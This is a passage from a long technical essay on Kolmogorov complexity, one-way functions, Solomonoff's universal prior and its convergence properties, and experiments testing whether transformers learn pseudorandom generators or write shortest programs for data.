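Coin tosses produce x with probability 2^-n, which is at most 2^c × (n + c) times the probability that f produces it. If the inverter fails with probability δ on the outputs of f, our method for K^t fails on at most a fraction 2^c × (n + c) × δ of all strings. Because K^t is mildly hard, this fraction must be at least 1/p(n), so δ is at least 1/(2^c × (n + c) × p(n)).

Every fast inverter therefore fails in a noticeable fraction of attempts, though that fraction may be small. Yao had shown in 1982 how to turn such a weakly one-way function into a proper one. We apply f to many independent inputs, so an inverter must succeed on all of them, and its chance of doing so becomes negligible.

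The converse uses pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. Their outputs have low K^t and strings of coin flips almost never do, so a program that computed K^t for every string could tell them apart. But a program that is allowed a few mistakes could make them all on the generator's outputs, which are normally a tiny share of all strings. Liu and Pass therefore build a generator that lengthens its seed by only about log n bits and keeps almost all of the seed's entropy. Its outputs are common enough that a program that is right about nearly all strings must be right about many of them.

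### Strings from other sources

The Liu–Pass theorem is about strings that a fair coin produces. In *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, Zimand (2024) considers any source that a fast program can simulate, and measures compression against K itself, with no time limit. He shows that one-way functions exist exactly when some such source has outputs that are hard to compress almost optimally. "Hard" means that, at all sufficiently large lengths n, every fast program fails more than 1% of the time to find a program for the output within about log² n bits of the shortest.

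Such a source can be built from a one-way function by using the function to make a pseudorandom generator. The source tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the source prints the generator's output on a short random seed, and otherwise it prints n coin flips. A good compressor would shrink the generator's outputs to less than √n bits but couldn't do this to the coin flips, so it would be a fast way to tell the two apart, which a pseudorandom generator is supposed to prevent.

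Conversely, if one-way functions do not exist, a fast program can estimate the probability P(x) of a typical output x from any such source, at least for infinitely many lengths. For nearly all outputs, K(x) is within a small multiple of log n of −log2 P(x), so the program can also estimate K(x). An algorithm by Bruno Bauwens and Zimand then uses the estimate to find a nearly shortest program. A fast program would thus be able to approximate an uncomputable quantity on almost every string that such a source produces. This is possible because the proof that K is uncomputable rules out only a program that is right for every string. It is also consistent with Chaitin's theorem, because the program would not prove its estimates.

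Prediction depends on the same assumption. Liu and Pass cite a 1990 result of Russell Impagliazzo and Levin that one-way functions exist exactly when no general fast method can take the beginning of a fast source's output and continue it with the right probabilities. In many of the results that Goldberg and colleagues survey, a procedure that separates structured objects from random ones yields a learning algorithm, even though the procedure does not output a short description.

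One-way functions would also break a link between compression and gambling. Without time limits, each bit that a program saves can double a gambler's money. Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024) show in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* that this fails for fast programs and fast betting strategies if one-way functions exist. Some sequences then have initial segments with fast programs only a tiny fraction as long as the segments, but no fast strategy can make money on these sequences at more than a tiny fraction of the maximum rate.

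### What nobody has proved

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Liu and Pass list candidates based on factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems, and point out that a quantum computer could break the first two. A proof that any function is one-way would also prove that P is not NP, because if P = NP, a fast program could invert every function that is fast to compute. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. Even a proof that P is not NP wouldn't settle whether one-way functions exist, because it would only show that some cases of a problem are hard, and a one-way function has to be hard to invert on typical inputs.

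A related assumption was shown to be false in October 2026. *3-SAT* is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form is true for some assignment of true and false to its n variables. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. An OpenAI algorithm refuted it. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the algorithm's running time as about 2^(n log log n/√(log n)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

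The Liu–Pass theorem and Zimand's result do not depend on the hypothesis. They require only that no program can invert a function in polynomial time, and the new algorithms still take far longer than that.

The refutation does rule out some stronger assumptions, which say that inverting a function on n bits takes 2^(cn) steps. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extend the new method from 3-SAT to every problem whose yes answers can be checked by a multitape Turing machine. If checking takes T steps, solving the problem takes 2^(T/√(log T)) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. To invert a function that such a machine computes in linear time, we can ask for the input one bit at a time, and checking each answer also takes linear time. So no such function takes 2^(cn) steps to invert. The same reasoning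 applies to K^t with a linear time limit on a universal multitape machine, so we can now compute it faster than by trying all 2^n programs.

But if computing the function takes more than about n√(log n) steps, the general method is no faster than trying every input. Fortnow likewise notes that the 3-SAT algorithm brings nothing new for other well-known problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, consider a slightly weaker hypothesis still plausible, namely that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. Similarly, one could still assume that some linear-time functions take more than 2^(n^0.99) steps to invert.

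None of this helps anyone recover the gigabyte's key. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates how large a formula must be before the new method's proved bound beats the best earlier bound. For counting solutions to formulas with as many clauses as variables, an improved analysis puts the threshold at about 2^420 clauses, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

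## How does a sum over programs become a prior, and what does it predict for a patternless-looking sequence?

Solomonoff's idea was to predict the next bit of a sequence by combining the predictions of every program that has printed the right bits so far, which works even for someone who cannot find the program behind the sequence. A program of n bits gets the weight 2^-n, the probability that n coin flips would spell it out. The total weight of the programs that print a string is the string's *prior probability*, the probability we give it before seeing any data. The halting problem prevents anyone from calculating these totals exactly, so they describe what a predictor with unlimited time would do.

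### Coin flips as input

The self-delimiting machines of the earlier sections print one string and halt. To predict a sequence, we need a machine that can go on for ever. A *monotone machine* reads its input one bit at a time, writes its output one bit at a time, and can never erase a bit it has written. Let U be a universal monotone machine, and let coin flips supply its input. The *universal prior* is

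M(x) = the probability that U's output begins with the string x.

Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, use that title as another name for it. We can also write M(x) as a sum. Call p a minimal program for x if U has read exactly p, and nothing more, when it writes the last bit of x. Then

M(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all minimal programs p for x.

Any longer input that starts with p also makes the output begin with x, but the term 2^-|p| already covers it, so the sum counts each such input once.

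A toy machine makes the calculation concrete. It isn't universal, since it can do only three things, depending on the first bits of its input:

- After 0, it prints 010101… for ever.
- After 10, it copies the rest of its input.
- After 11, it prints 01 and then runs for ever without printing anything else.

Its output begins with 01 with probability 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/4 = 13/16, where 1/16 is the chance that the input begins with 1001. The output begins with 010 with probability 1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32, and with 011 with probability 1/32.

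Solomonoff's prediction for the next bit b after a string x is the conditional probability

M(b|x) = M(xb) / M(x).

On the toy machine, the bit after 01 is a 0 with probability 17/26, or about 65 percent, and a 1 with probability 1/26. After 0101, the probability that the next bit is 0 rises to 65/66. By then, inputs that led to a wrong bit or to no bit have dropped out of the sum and the others have kept their original weights, which is ordinary Bayesian updating. McQueen and Müller (2026) write in *Realism about the external world* that the probability of a next bit b after a sequence x is large when xb is the more compressible continuation.

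The input 10 on the toy machine shows where chance enters M. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish deterministic programs, which contain everything they need to print their output, from *samplers*, which keep reading coin flips after their own text ends and use them as random bits. The simplest sampler copies the flips to the output, so it behaves exactly like a fair coin. If its text takes w bits, it contributes 2^-(w+n) to the prior probability of every string of n bits. Every string therefore has a positive prior probability, and "these are coin flips" is one of the hypotheses weighted in M.

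After 01, the toy machine's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to only 18/26. The missing 8/26 is the probability that the machine has printed its last bit. A function ν that assigns probabilities to strings is a *semimeasure* if it gives the empty string at most 1 and

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x) for every string x.

A semimeasure is a probability measure if the empty string gets exactly 1 and the probabilities of each string's two one-bit extensions add up to the probability of the string itself. M is only a semimeasure, because some programs stop printing and the halting problem prevents us from removing them all. Solomonoff also described a normalized version, which scales up the two probabilities for the next bit at each step until they add to one. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that a program can approximate M(x) from below, with estimates that never get worse. A program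 can also approximate the normalized version, but its estimates may move away from the true value before they approach it again.

### The same prior as a mixture of hypotheses

Like Chaitin's universal machine, a universal monotone machine can read i zeros and a 1 as the instruction to imitate machine number i. Coin flips then choose machine number i with probability 2^-(i+1), and the remaining flips become that machine's input. Let P_i(x) be the probability that machine i, fed with coin flips, produces output beginning with x. Then

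M(x) = the sum of 2^-(i+1) × P_i(x) over all i.

M is therefore a weighted average, or *mixture*. Each P_i is a hypothesis about the source of the data, and its weight is its prior probability. Sterkenburg explains that the P_i are exactly the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. They include every probability measure that a program can compute, such as those for a fair coin, a coin that lands heads six times in ten, the record of Eagle's two dice and a source that always prints the digits of π.

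Another numbering of the machines would give other weights. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, use the weight 2^-K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for the semimeasure ν. Every universal prior M then satisfies

M(x) ≥ c × 2^-K(ν) × ν(x) for all strings x,

where the constant c depends on M but not on x or ν. This property is called *dominance*. However well a hypothesis ν fits the data, M gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ν does.

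We can now define a universal prior by feeding coin flips to a universal machine, by taking a mixture, or by choosing any semimeasure that a program can approximate from below and that dominates all other such semimeasures. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) examined how these definitions relate in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. Priors defined in any of these ways agree up to constant factors. According to Sterkenburg, the first two definitions give exactly the same set of functions, as long as a program can compute the mixture's weights. Dominance is a slightly weaker requirement, and Lattimore and Hutter (2013) note in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that some semimeasures meet it without being mixtures.

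Levin included semimeasures among the hypotheses to solve a problem with mixing only proper probability measures, as one of Solomonoff's 1964 proposals did. No program can list exactly the computable measures, for the same reason that none can list exactly Church's selection rules, so a program cannot even approximate that mixture from below. A program can list all the semimeasures in Levin's mixture, and the mixture is itself a semimeasure of the same kind.

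No computable predictor could replace Solomonoff's prior, because none can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, we can write a program that runs it at each step and prints a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. The program's output is a computable sequence that the predictor never learns.

### Levin's coding theorem

M adds up the weights of many programs, while K(x) depends only on the shortest. A string with no short program might still have a large total weight if a huge number of long programs printed it. Levin's *coding theorem* rules this out for programs that halt. Let Q(x) be the probability that a universal self-delimiting machine fed with coin flips prints exactly x and halts. This is the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p for x. The theorem states that

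K(x) = −log2 Q(x), up to a constant that does not depend on x.

One half is immediate. The shortest program contributes 2^-K(x) to the sum, so Q(x) is at least that large.

For the other half, we have to turn a large total weight into one short program. We run all programs side by side and keep a running total for each string x. Whenever the largest power of 2 below the total for x changes, say to 2^-k, we reserve a new program of k + 1 bits for x. At the end, 2^-k is below Q(x) but at least half as large, so the last program we reserved has at most −log2 Q(x) + 2 bits. The reserved programs for x use up at most

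2^-(k+1) + 2^-(k+2) + … = 2^-k < Q(x)

of the total of 1 that Kraft's inequality allows. Since the values of Q(x) for all strings add up to at most 1, there is room for every program we reserve. The converse of Kraft's inequality, which also served in the proof of the Levin–Schnorr theorem, then gives us a machine with these programs, and the universal machine can imitate it at a fixed cost in bits.

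If enough long programs print the same string, a shorter program must print it too. For example, if a million different programs of 1,000 bits each print a string, their total weight is about 2^-980, so the string must also have a program of about 980 bits, plus the constant.

The match between M and program length is a little looser. Sterkenburg notes that −log2 M(x) can differ from the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x by more than any constant. For strings of n bits, however, M adds up to at most 1. If we first spend K(n) bits on describing the length, the construction above works for M too, and it gives

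−log2 M(x) − c ≤ K(x) ≤ −log2 M(x) + K(n) + c.

For a string of a million bits, K(n) is at most a few dozen bits on a reasonable machine. So, to a good approximation, a string of that length with a large prior probability is one with a short program.

### Why M predicts almost as well as any program

Over a whole string, a predictor's log losses add up to −log2 of the product of the probabilities it gave to the bits, and this product is the probability that the predictor gives to the string. So M's total log loss on x is −log2 M(x), and the total for a computable predictor μ is −log2 μ(x). Let w be the weight of μ in the mixture. Since M(x) is at least w × μ(x),

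−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 μ(x) + log2(1/w).

M's total log loss therefore exceeds that of μ by at most log2(1/w) bits, which is K(μ) up to a constant. The one-line proof makes no assumption about where the data come from, so the bound holds for every string, including one chosen by an adversary.

Suppose a forecaster gives 1 a probability of 0.9 every time, and this rule has a weight of 2^-100 in M. If 900,000 of the first million bits are ones, the forecaster's total loss is about 469,000 bits. M's total is at most about 469,100 bits, and it never exceeds the forecaster's by more than 100 bits, however long the sequence gets.

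A program that prints the sequence predicts every bit with no loss. If its weight is 2^-300, M's total loss over the infinite sequence is at most 300 bits. Each time M gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, its loss is at least one bit, so this can happen at most 300 times.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a related bound for data that a computable source μ really generates. At each step, let p be the true probability of a 1 and q the probability that M gives it. Predicting with q instead of p adds at least (2/ln 2) × (p − q)² bits to the expected log loss, by a standard inequality. The expected extra losses can add up to no more than log2(1/w) bits, so

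the expected sum of (p − q)² over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) + c.

The factor ln 2 / 2 is about 0.347, so for a source with a 1,000-bit description, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most 347, apart from the constant. The expected number of predictions that miss the true probability by 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 34,700 over the entire infinite future. A sum of infinitely many squares is finite only if the terms tend to zero, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Hutter and Muchnik also showed that a much larger total error is very unlikely. For a closely related measure of error, the chance that the total exceeds its bound by c is at most e^(−c/2).

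*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* pointed out in 2009 that M converges fast overall but still predicts badly at occasional positions in a sequence, those with a short description. Hutter and Muchnik calculate that after n zeros, M gives a 1 a probability of 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor, because a program that prints n zeros and then a 1 has to specify n. Because 1,000,000 has a much shorter description than most seven-digit numbers, M gives a 1 a higher probability after exactly a million zeros than after, say, 1,386,207.

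### A 300-bit program against a fair coin

The bounds allow M to take hundreds of bits to learn a sequence, but they don't specify when the learning happens. For a sequence that looks patternless, nearly all of the learning has no visible effect on M's predictions until the end. We can see this in a mixture of just two hypotheses. One is a 300-bit program that prints the sequence, with weight 2^-300. The other is a fair coin, with weight 2^-10.

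The program predicts every bit with certainty, so its weight stays at 2^-300 as long as the data match. The coin gives any n bits a probability of 2^-n, which reduces its weight to 2^-(10+n). After n matching bits, the odds of the program against the coin are therefore

2^-300 : 2^-(10+n) = 2^(n−290) : 1.

Each bit that matches the program's output doubles the odds in favor of the program over the coin, and the two hypotheses are equally probable after 290 bits. If the odds are r to 1 in favor of the program, the bit it predicts has probability (r + 1/2) / (r + 1), since the coin also produces that bit half the time.

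| Matching bits seen | Odds of the program against the coin | Probability of the program's next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2^290 | 0.5000 |
| 270 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 0.5000 |
| 280 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.5005 |
| 285 | 1 to 32 | 0.515 |
| 290 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 295 | 32 to 1 | 0.985 |
| 300 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.9995 |

Every bit contributed the same amount of evidence, even though the mixture's predictions barely changed over the first 280 bits and changed almost completely over the next 20. The first 280 raised the odds from 1 in 2^290 to 1 in 1,024, but a hypothesis with odds of 1 in 1,024 still has almost no influence on the prediction. The log loss confirms this, since the mixture loses 290 bits in total over the infinite sequence and has lost 289 of them after the first 290 bits.

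The program and the coin hypothesis have equal weight after 290 bits rather than 300 because describing the coin hypothesis takes 10 bits. For a 1,000-bit program, this would happen after 990 bits. If the 300-bit program matches the first 300 bits and then fails, the mixture's log loss on the failed bit is about 11 bits. The program's weight then falls to zero, and the probability of each further bit returns to 1/2.

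The full prior contains many more programs than these two, and some will match the first few hundred bits by accident, but this makes little difference for a typical string. M adds up to at most 1 over the 2^n strings of n bits, so the average per string is at most 2^-n, and the combined weight of the accidental matches is rarely much more than that. They can make up for the coin's low weight of 2^-10 and so delay the change by about ten bits. A shorter program for the same sequence would make the change happen earlier. In every case, the 300-bit program keeps M's total loss below 300 bits.

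The first million binary digits of π, one of our earlier patternless-looking sequences, have a 928-bit program on our Python machine. By the same calculation, M would assign a probability close to 1 to each further correct digit after at most about 930 binary digits, or 280 decimal ones, so Shanks's 607 decimal places would have been more than enough.

For the gigabyte that ChaCha20 produced from a random key, the program is under 4,300 bits long. M would therefore do about as well as random guessing on roughly the first 540 bytes, then predict almost all of the remaining eight billion bits correctly. If ChaCha20 is secure, a fast predictor without the key would have a total log loss of about eight billion bits on the file, compared with about 4,300 for M, because M has no limit on computation and can run the cipher with every possible key.

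### Law mixed with noise

Most real data follow a rule only approximately. Suppose a faulty channel flips each bit of the 300-bit program's output with a probability of 1/10. No short program prints the resulting sequence, but a sampler can run the program and use further coin flips to keep each bit with a probability of 0.9 and change it otherwise. On average, each bit now multiplies the odds favoring the sampler over the coin by 2^0.531 instead of 2, because the noise has an entropy of 0.469 bits per bit, which even someone who knows the rule can't predict.

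To make up the same deficit of 290 bits, the sampler therefore needs about 546 bits of data, plus a few more because its text must also state the noise rate. After that, M's probability for the program's bit settles near 0.9, which is as high as it should be. If the channel flips four bits in ten, each bit of data provides only 0.029 bits of evidence, and the sampler needs about 10,000 bits. Noise delays the discovery of a rule, but the change still comes, and its timing depends on the length of the rule and the amount of noise.

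A coin's unknown bias can be any real number from 0 to 1. Most of these numbers have no finite description, so the source may not be a computable measure. M can still learn the bias, because it predicts almost as well as a simple rule that learns it. The gambler in an earlier section used such a rule, estimating the chance of a 1 as (a + 1)/(a + b + 2) after a ones and b zeros. The rule has a short program, so M's total loss is at most a constant number of bits higher than the rule's, whatever the bias.

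Troiani and Murfet generalized this to a large class of statistical models with continuous parameters. For each model, they built one monotone machine that uses coin flips to draw parameter values from a prior, at a finer and finer resolution as it goes on, and prints data according to them. The probability it gives to any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability that a Bayesian statistician would calculate by averaging over all parameter values. Because M dominates this machine, for n independent observations it satisfies

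−log M(data) ≤ n × (average loss of the best parameters) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

Here λ, the *learning coefficient*, measures the model's effective complexity, and m, the *multiplicity*, is a whole number that equals 1 for ordinary models. In those models λ is half the number of parameters. For a coin of unknown bias λ is 1/2, so learning the bias from a million tosses takes about 10 bits. The formula is an upper bound, and M may do better if the data contain a regularity that the model misses.

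### What M does on truly random sequences

Solomonoff's bound shows that M's predictions for fair coin flips approach 1/2 with probability one. If the fair-coin distribution has weight 2^-10 in M, the expected sum of squared errors over the infinite sequence is at most 3.47. But "with probability one" allows exceptions, and a theory of individual random sequences ought to identify them.

Marcus Hutter and Muchnik showed that, for some choices of M, there is a Martin-Löf random sequence on which M does not converge. Many would have expected M to converge on all of these sequences, since they pass every effective test and M can be used to define them. Levin had shown that a sequence is Martin-Löf random for a computable measure μ exactly when the ratio M(x)/μ(x) stays below some fixed bound for all its initial segments x. Li and Vitányi's textbook contained a proof that M always converges on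 such sequences, until Hutter found a gap in it before his result with Muchnik.

The construction starts with a universal prior M and builds a sequence α one bit at a time. If x is the first n−1 bits, the nth bit is 0 if M(x0) is at most 2^-n, and 1 otherwise. M(x0) and M(x1) add up to no more than M(x), so if M(x) is at most 2^-(n−1), at least one of them is at most 2^-n, and the rule gives a bit for which this holds. M therefore never assigns the first n bits of α more than 2^-n, and α is random by Levin's criterion.

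If we read α as a binary number between 0 and 1, a program can approximate it from below. As the program's estimates of M rise, it sometimes changes a 0 in its estimate of α to a 1, which increases that estimate. Since α is also random, it is the halting probability Ω of some universal machine.

Let ν be the semimeasure that spreads its probability evenly over all numbers from 0 to α. A program can approximate ν from below too, so every universal prior has to include it. When the next bit of α is 0, numbers that share α's earlier bits but continue with a 1 are larger than α. Those numbers have zero probability under ν, so ν gives the 0 a probability of 1. When the next bit of α is 1, ν gives it a probability of less than 1/2. A gambler who followed ν would double the stake on each 0 and lose money on each 1, but would never make an unlimited profit, which is why α can still be random. However,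 ν's predictions on this sequence never settle to 1/2.

Hutter and Muchnik mixed eight parts of ν with one part of M. The mixture is also a universal prior, and it gives the next bit of α a probability of at least 2/3 at a fixed fraction of positions. A second proof mixes in only a tiny amount of a similar semimeasure, but it doesn't establish whether convergence fails for the original M or for the altered one.

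This left open whether a better choice of weights could avoid the failure. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no universal mixture converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences, so we can't prefer one mixture to the others on that ground.

The easier of their two proofs uses the lost probability that makes M a semimeasure. They define a semimeasure that agrees with M on all the initial segments of α but gives no probability to a 1 wherever α has a 0. Because the two agree on those segments, the new semimeasure's share of the mixture stays constant along α. At each 0 in α, it loses the probability that M gives to the 1, so M loses a fixed fraction of that amount. The fair coin also keeps a minimum share of the mixture on any random sequence, so M's probability for the 1 cannot tend to zero. At every 0 in α, M's probabilities for 0 and 1 therefore add up to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount,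 and they cannot both converge to 1/2. A longer argument shows that M's probabilities for the bits that actually occur do not converge to 1/2 either.

*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends Hutter and Muchnik's result, and the easier one by Lattimore and Hutter, from the fair coin to every computable measure whose predictions always stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. One example is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6.

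These failures don't matter to a forecaster predicting real coin tosses, because the sequences on which M fails have measure zero. Producing α would also require a solution to the halting problem, because α depends on M itself. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof that every universal prior converges on all *2-random* sequences, those that pass even tests that can use a solution to the halting problem. Almost all sequences are 2-random. Still, a sequence's being random is not equivalent to M learning to predict it with the right probabilities. M fails on some random sequences, and Hutter and Muchnik found non-random sequences on which M's predictions converge to those of the measure in question.

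Convergence on every random sequence is possible if we give up dominance over all semimeasures. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a semimeasure W that a program can approximate from below and that converges on every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a computable measure. W mixes only proper measures and near-measures that behave like proper ones up to some length and then stop. When Lattimore and Hutter wrote in 2013, nobody knew how fast W converges. They also left open whether a universal prior that is not a mixture might converge on the random sequences where universal mixtures fail.

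The lost probability also matters for sequences that are predictable only in places. Suppose that every second bit repeats the one before it, while no program can describe the source of the others. The log-loss bound limits only M's total loss, so gains on the other bits could offset losses on the predictable ones. In 2009, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* listed whether M learns the predictable bits as an open question. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that Lattimore and colleagues answered it in 2011. The probability that the normalized version of M gives to the predictable bits converges to 1, but the probability that M itself gives them can fail to.

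## Do trained models find the short program behind patternless data?

Solomonoff's predictor would learn any sequence that has a short program, but nobody can run it. Researchers can instead train a neural network on similar data and see whether it predicts new data better than guessing. Pseudorandom generators are a good test of this method because the experimenter knows the program the network has to find.

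We can learn much more from success in such a test than from failure. Suppose a network, fixed in advance, predicts a string of n bits with a total log loss of n − 30 bits. If the bits were coin flips, this would happen with probability at most 2^-30, by the same inequality that limits a gambler's winnings at fair odds, so the string almost certainly has a pattern. If the network does no better than guessing, another network might still succeed, or the same one might after longer training. For example, the networks of Finzi and colleagues made no progress on rule 30, which a fast program predicts perfectly.

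### Linear generators

The rule of a linear congruential generator depends on three numbers: the multiplier a, the increment c and the modulus m. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 100,000 sequences from such generators. They tested the networks on sequences whose a and c did not occur in the training data. A network's parameters stay fixed during the test, so it has to infer each new rule from the numbers in the sequence. A single-layer transformer could do this with m = 2,048.

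The network learned a method that works on binary digits. In the earlier example with m = 16, the sequence is 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9. The last two binary digits repeat every four numbers, so they can be copied from four places back. The higher digits are also easier to predict from there, because each number is 4 more than the one four places back (0, 4, 8, 12 or 3, 7, 11, 15), starting again from 0 at 16. In general, the network looks back 2^k places, where 2^k is the largest power of two that the sequence so far allows. It copies the last k digits and computes the higher ones from the simpler sequence made of every 2^k-th number. Its accuracy therefore rises in steps, at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th number and so on.

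Tao and colleagues confirmed this by removing connections from the network. When they kept only its strongest link to an earlier number, the network could still copy the low digits but not the high ones. It had received the numbers as 2,048 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from the sequences alone that the numbers have binary digits.

If m also varies, the network needs at least three layers. One part estimates m from the largest number so far. When Tao and colleagues replaced that part's output with its output for a sequence with m = 1,024, the network often began to predict numbers below 1,024, although the true m was 2,048. Other parts sort the numbers by their remainders after division by small primes and their products. In this harder setting, the networks could predict sequences with unseen moduli up to 2^16.

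With a fixed modulus m, a two-layer network reached perfect accuracy for m up to 2^32, but it needed far more data than the problem requires. The length of sequence it needed grew roughly as the fourth root of m, doubling each time m became 16 times larger. The algebraic method described earlier needs only three numbers, however large m is. The universal prior M would need more, because it isn't given the form of the rule. A Python program that prints such a sequence in binary, with its three constants written out, is about 650 bits long. Each number supplies 32 bits of evidence, so M would predict well after about twenty numbers.

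The networks also learned in two stages. They first learned to copy when a sequence was short enough to repeat within the numbers they could see. Much later, and rather suddenly, they learned the rule for longer sequences. Someone who stopped training between the stages would have concluded that the networks could only copy.

### Permuted generators

Tao and Barkeshli gave transformers the harder task of predicting permuted generators, which scramble each state before outputting it. They used several versions, with moduli m from 2^14 to 2^22, and again tested the networks on new values of a and c. A network passed 90 percent accuracy after reading about √m/2 outputs, which is 128 for m = 2^16 and 1,024 for m = 2^22. A single network could also learn several kinds of generator at once, but it then needed up to 512 outputs at m = 2^16.

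A separate test used an unscrambled linear generator that printed only the top digits of its state. Even when the generator printed a single bit of its 16-bit state at each step, the network predicted the 256th bit correctly 95 percent of the time.

These predictions are impressive, but the networks again use far more data than necessary. For m = 2^22, there are 2^20 values of a and 2^21 values of c that give the generator its longest period, and 2^22 starting states, so specifying one combination takes 63 bits. Each output has 11 bits, so an observer who knew the type of generator and could try every combination would need only six or seven outputs instead of 1,024. The network's advantage is speed. Tao and Barkeshli estimate that the work of an exhaustive search grows as m^2.5, whereas the network's work grew as about m^0.53 over most of the range they tested.

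Large moduli were hard to learn directly. At m = 2^20, a network that started from random parameters predicted the 640th output with only 4 percent accuracy after 75,000 training steps. Guessing would give about 0.1 percent, so the network had learned some structure but not the rule. Training worked when Tao and Barkeshli started from a network that had already learned m = 2^18 and mixed in a few sequences from the smaller generator, beginning with 1 percent of the data. On the easier problem, the network learns a useful way to represent the outputs, which it can reuse on the harder one. In the smaller networks, they found that outputs with the same pattern of zeros, up to rotation, lay close together, which suits a generator that rotates its bits.

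If the square-root rule held up to the 128-bit state of NumPy's default generator, a network would need 2^63 outputs, or about nine billion billion. This is only a rough extrapolation, because the rule comes from states of at most 22 bits, and a better method could need far fewer outputs. For example, the published attack for known a and m recovers the generator's state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time, according to Tao and Barkeshli. A transformer's failure on NumPy's generator would therefore not be evidence that the output has no usable pattern.

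The size of the network need not be the obstacle. In *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, Li and Zeng (2025) proved that a one-layer transformer can implement a linear congruential generator, and that a seventeen-layer transformer that writes out its intermediate steps can implement the Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator with a period of 2^19937 − 1. But the proofs specify these networks' parameters, and training may not find them. Li and Zeng also trained networks on Mersenne Twister output and reached nearly perfect accuracy, but they measured it on the training data, at most 4,096 numbers, so a network could have reached that score by memorizing them.

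### Asking for the program itself

A network that predicts a sequence is not a short program for it. Tao and Barkeshli's network for 22-bit states has 52 million parameters, while the generator takes a few lines of code. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews a similar result for language models. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only on text, predicted image data well enough to compress it to 48.0 percent of its size, compared with 61.7 percent for PNG. But the test data came to only one gigabyte, so large models do worse than ordinary compression programs if we count the model as part of the description, as Kolmogorov complexity requires.

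*The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asks models to read a sequence of bytes and write the shortest Python program that prints it. One example is 74 bytes long and contains runs that go up in steps of 3, 1 and 5, between stretches of irregular numbers. The compression program gzip cannot shorten its 592 bits because it looks for repeated blocks. Compressing the sequence with a language model's predictions reduces it to 416 bits, and a program that specifies the runs takes 320.

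They used recordings of speech, human DNA and Wikipedia text, usually in pieces of 128 bytes, and also synthetic sequences from random programs in a small language of their own. This table gives the percentage of sequences for which each model wrote a correct program, whatever its length:

| Model | 8-bit audio | DNA | Text | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 33.3 |
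| GPT-4o | 36.4 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 44.7 |
| SeqCoder 8B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 |

Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o are general models from 2024, so their scores are outdated. Yoran and colleagues trained SeqCoder on a million synthetic programs, each paired with its output.

GPT-4o's higher scores on natural data are misleading. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of the correct programs by GPT-4o and Llama and found that over 95 percent of those for natural data just repeated the input in some form, which compresses nothing. On synthetic data only 20 percent did this, but GPT-4o's correct programs were on average 1.65 times as long as the gzip-compressed sequence, compared with 0.56 times for SeqCoder's. On natural data, however, SeqCoder almost never wrote a correct program for a full piece.

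Anyone can check a success in this test by running the program. If the model fails on a synthetic sequence, it has missed a program that the experimenters already have. Failures on speech or DNA are harder to interpret, because nobody knows the shortest program for such data, and there may be none much shorter than the data itself.

No weighting of candidate rules can recover a rule that the model never proposed, as Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) note in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*. They had GPT-4 propose six rules for each of a set of small grid puzzles, then weighted the rules by brevity and fit to the examples. M avoids the problem of missing rules only because it includes every program.

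### Training on the output of random programs

A more direct way to approximate M is to train a network on the kind of data that M describes. Suppose each training string comes from a source that we draw at random, with fixed weights, and let ξ(x) be the resulting probability of the string x. For a network that gives x the probability ρ(x), the average log loss is

the entropy of ξ + the average of log2(ξ(x)/ρ(x)).

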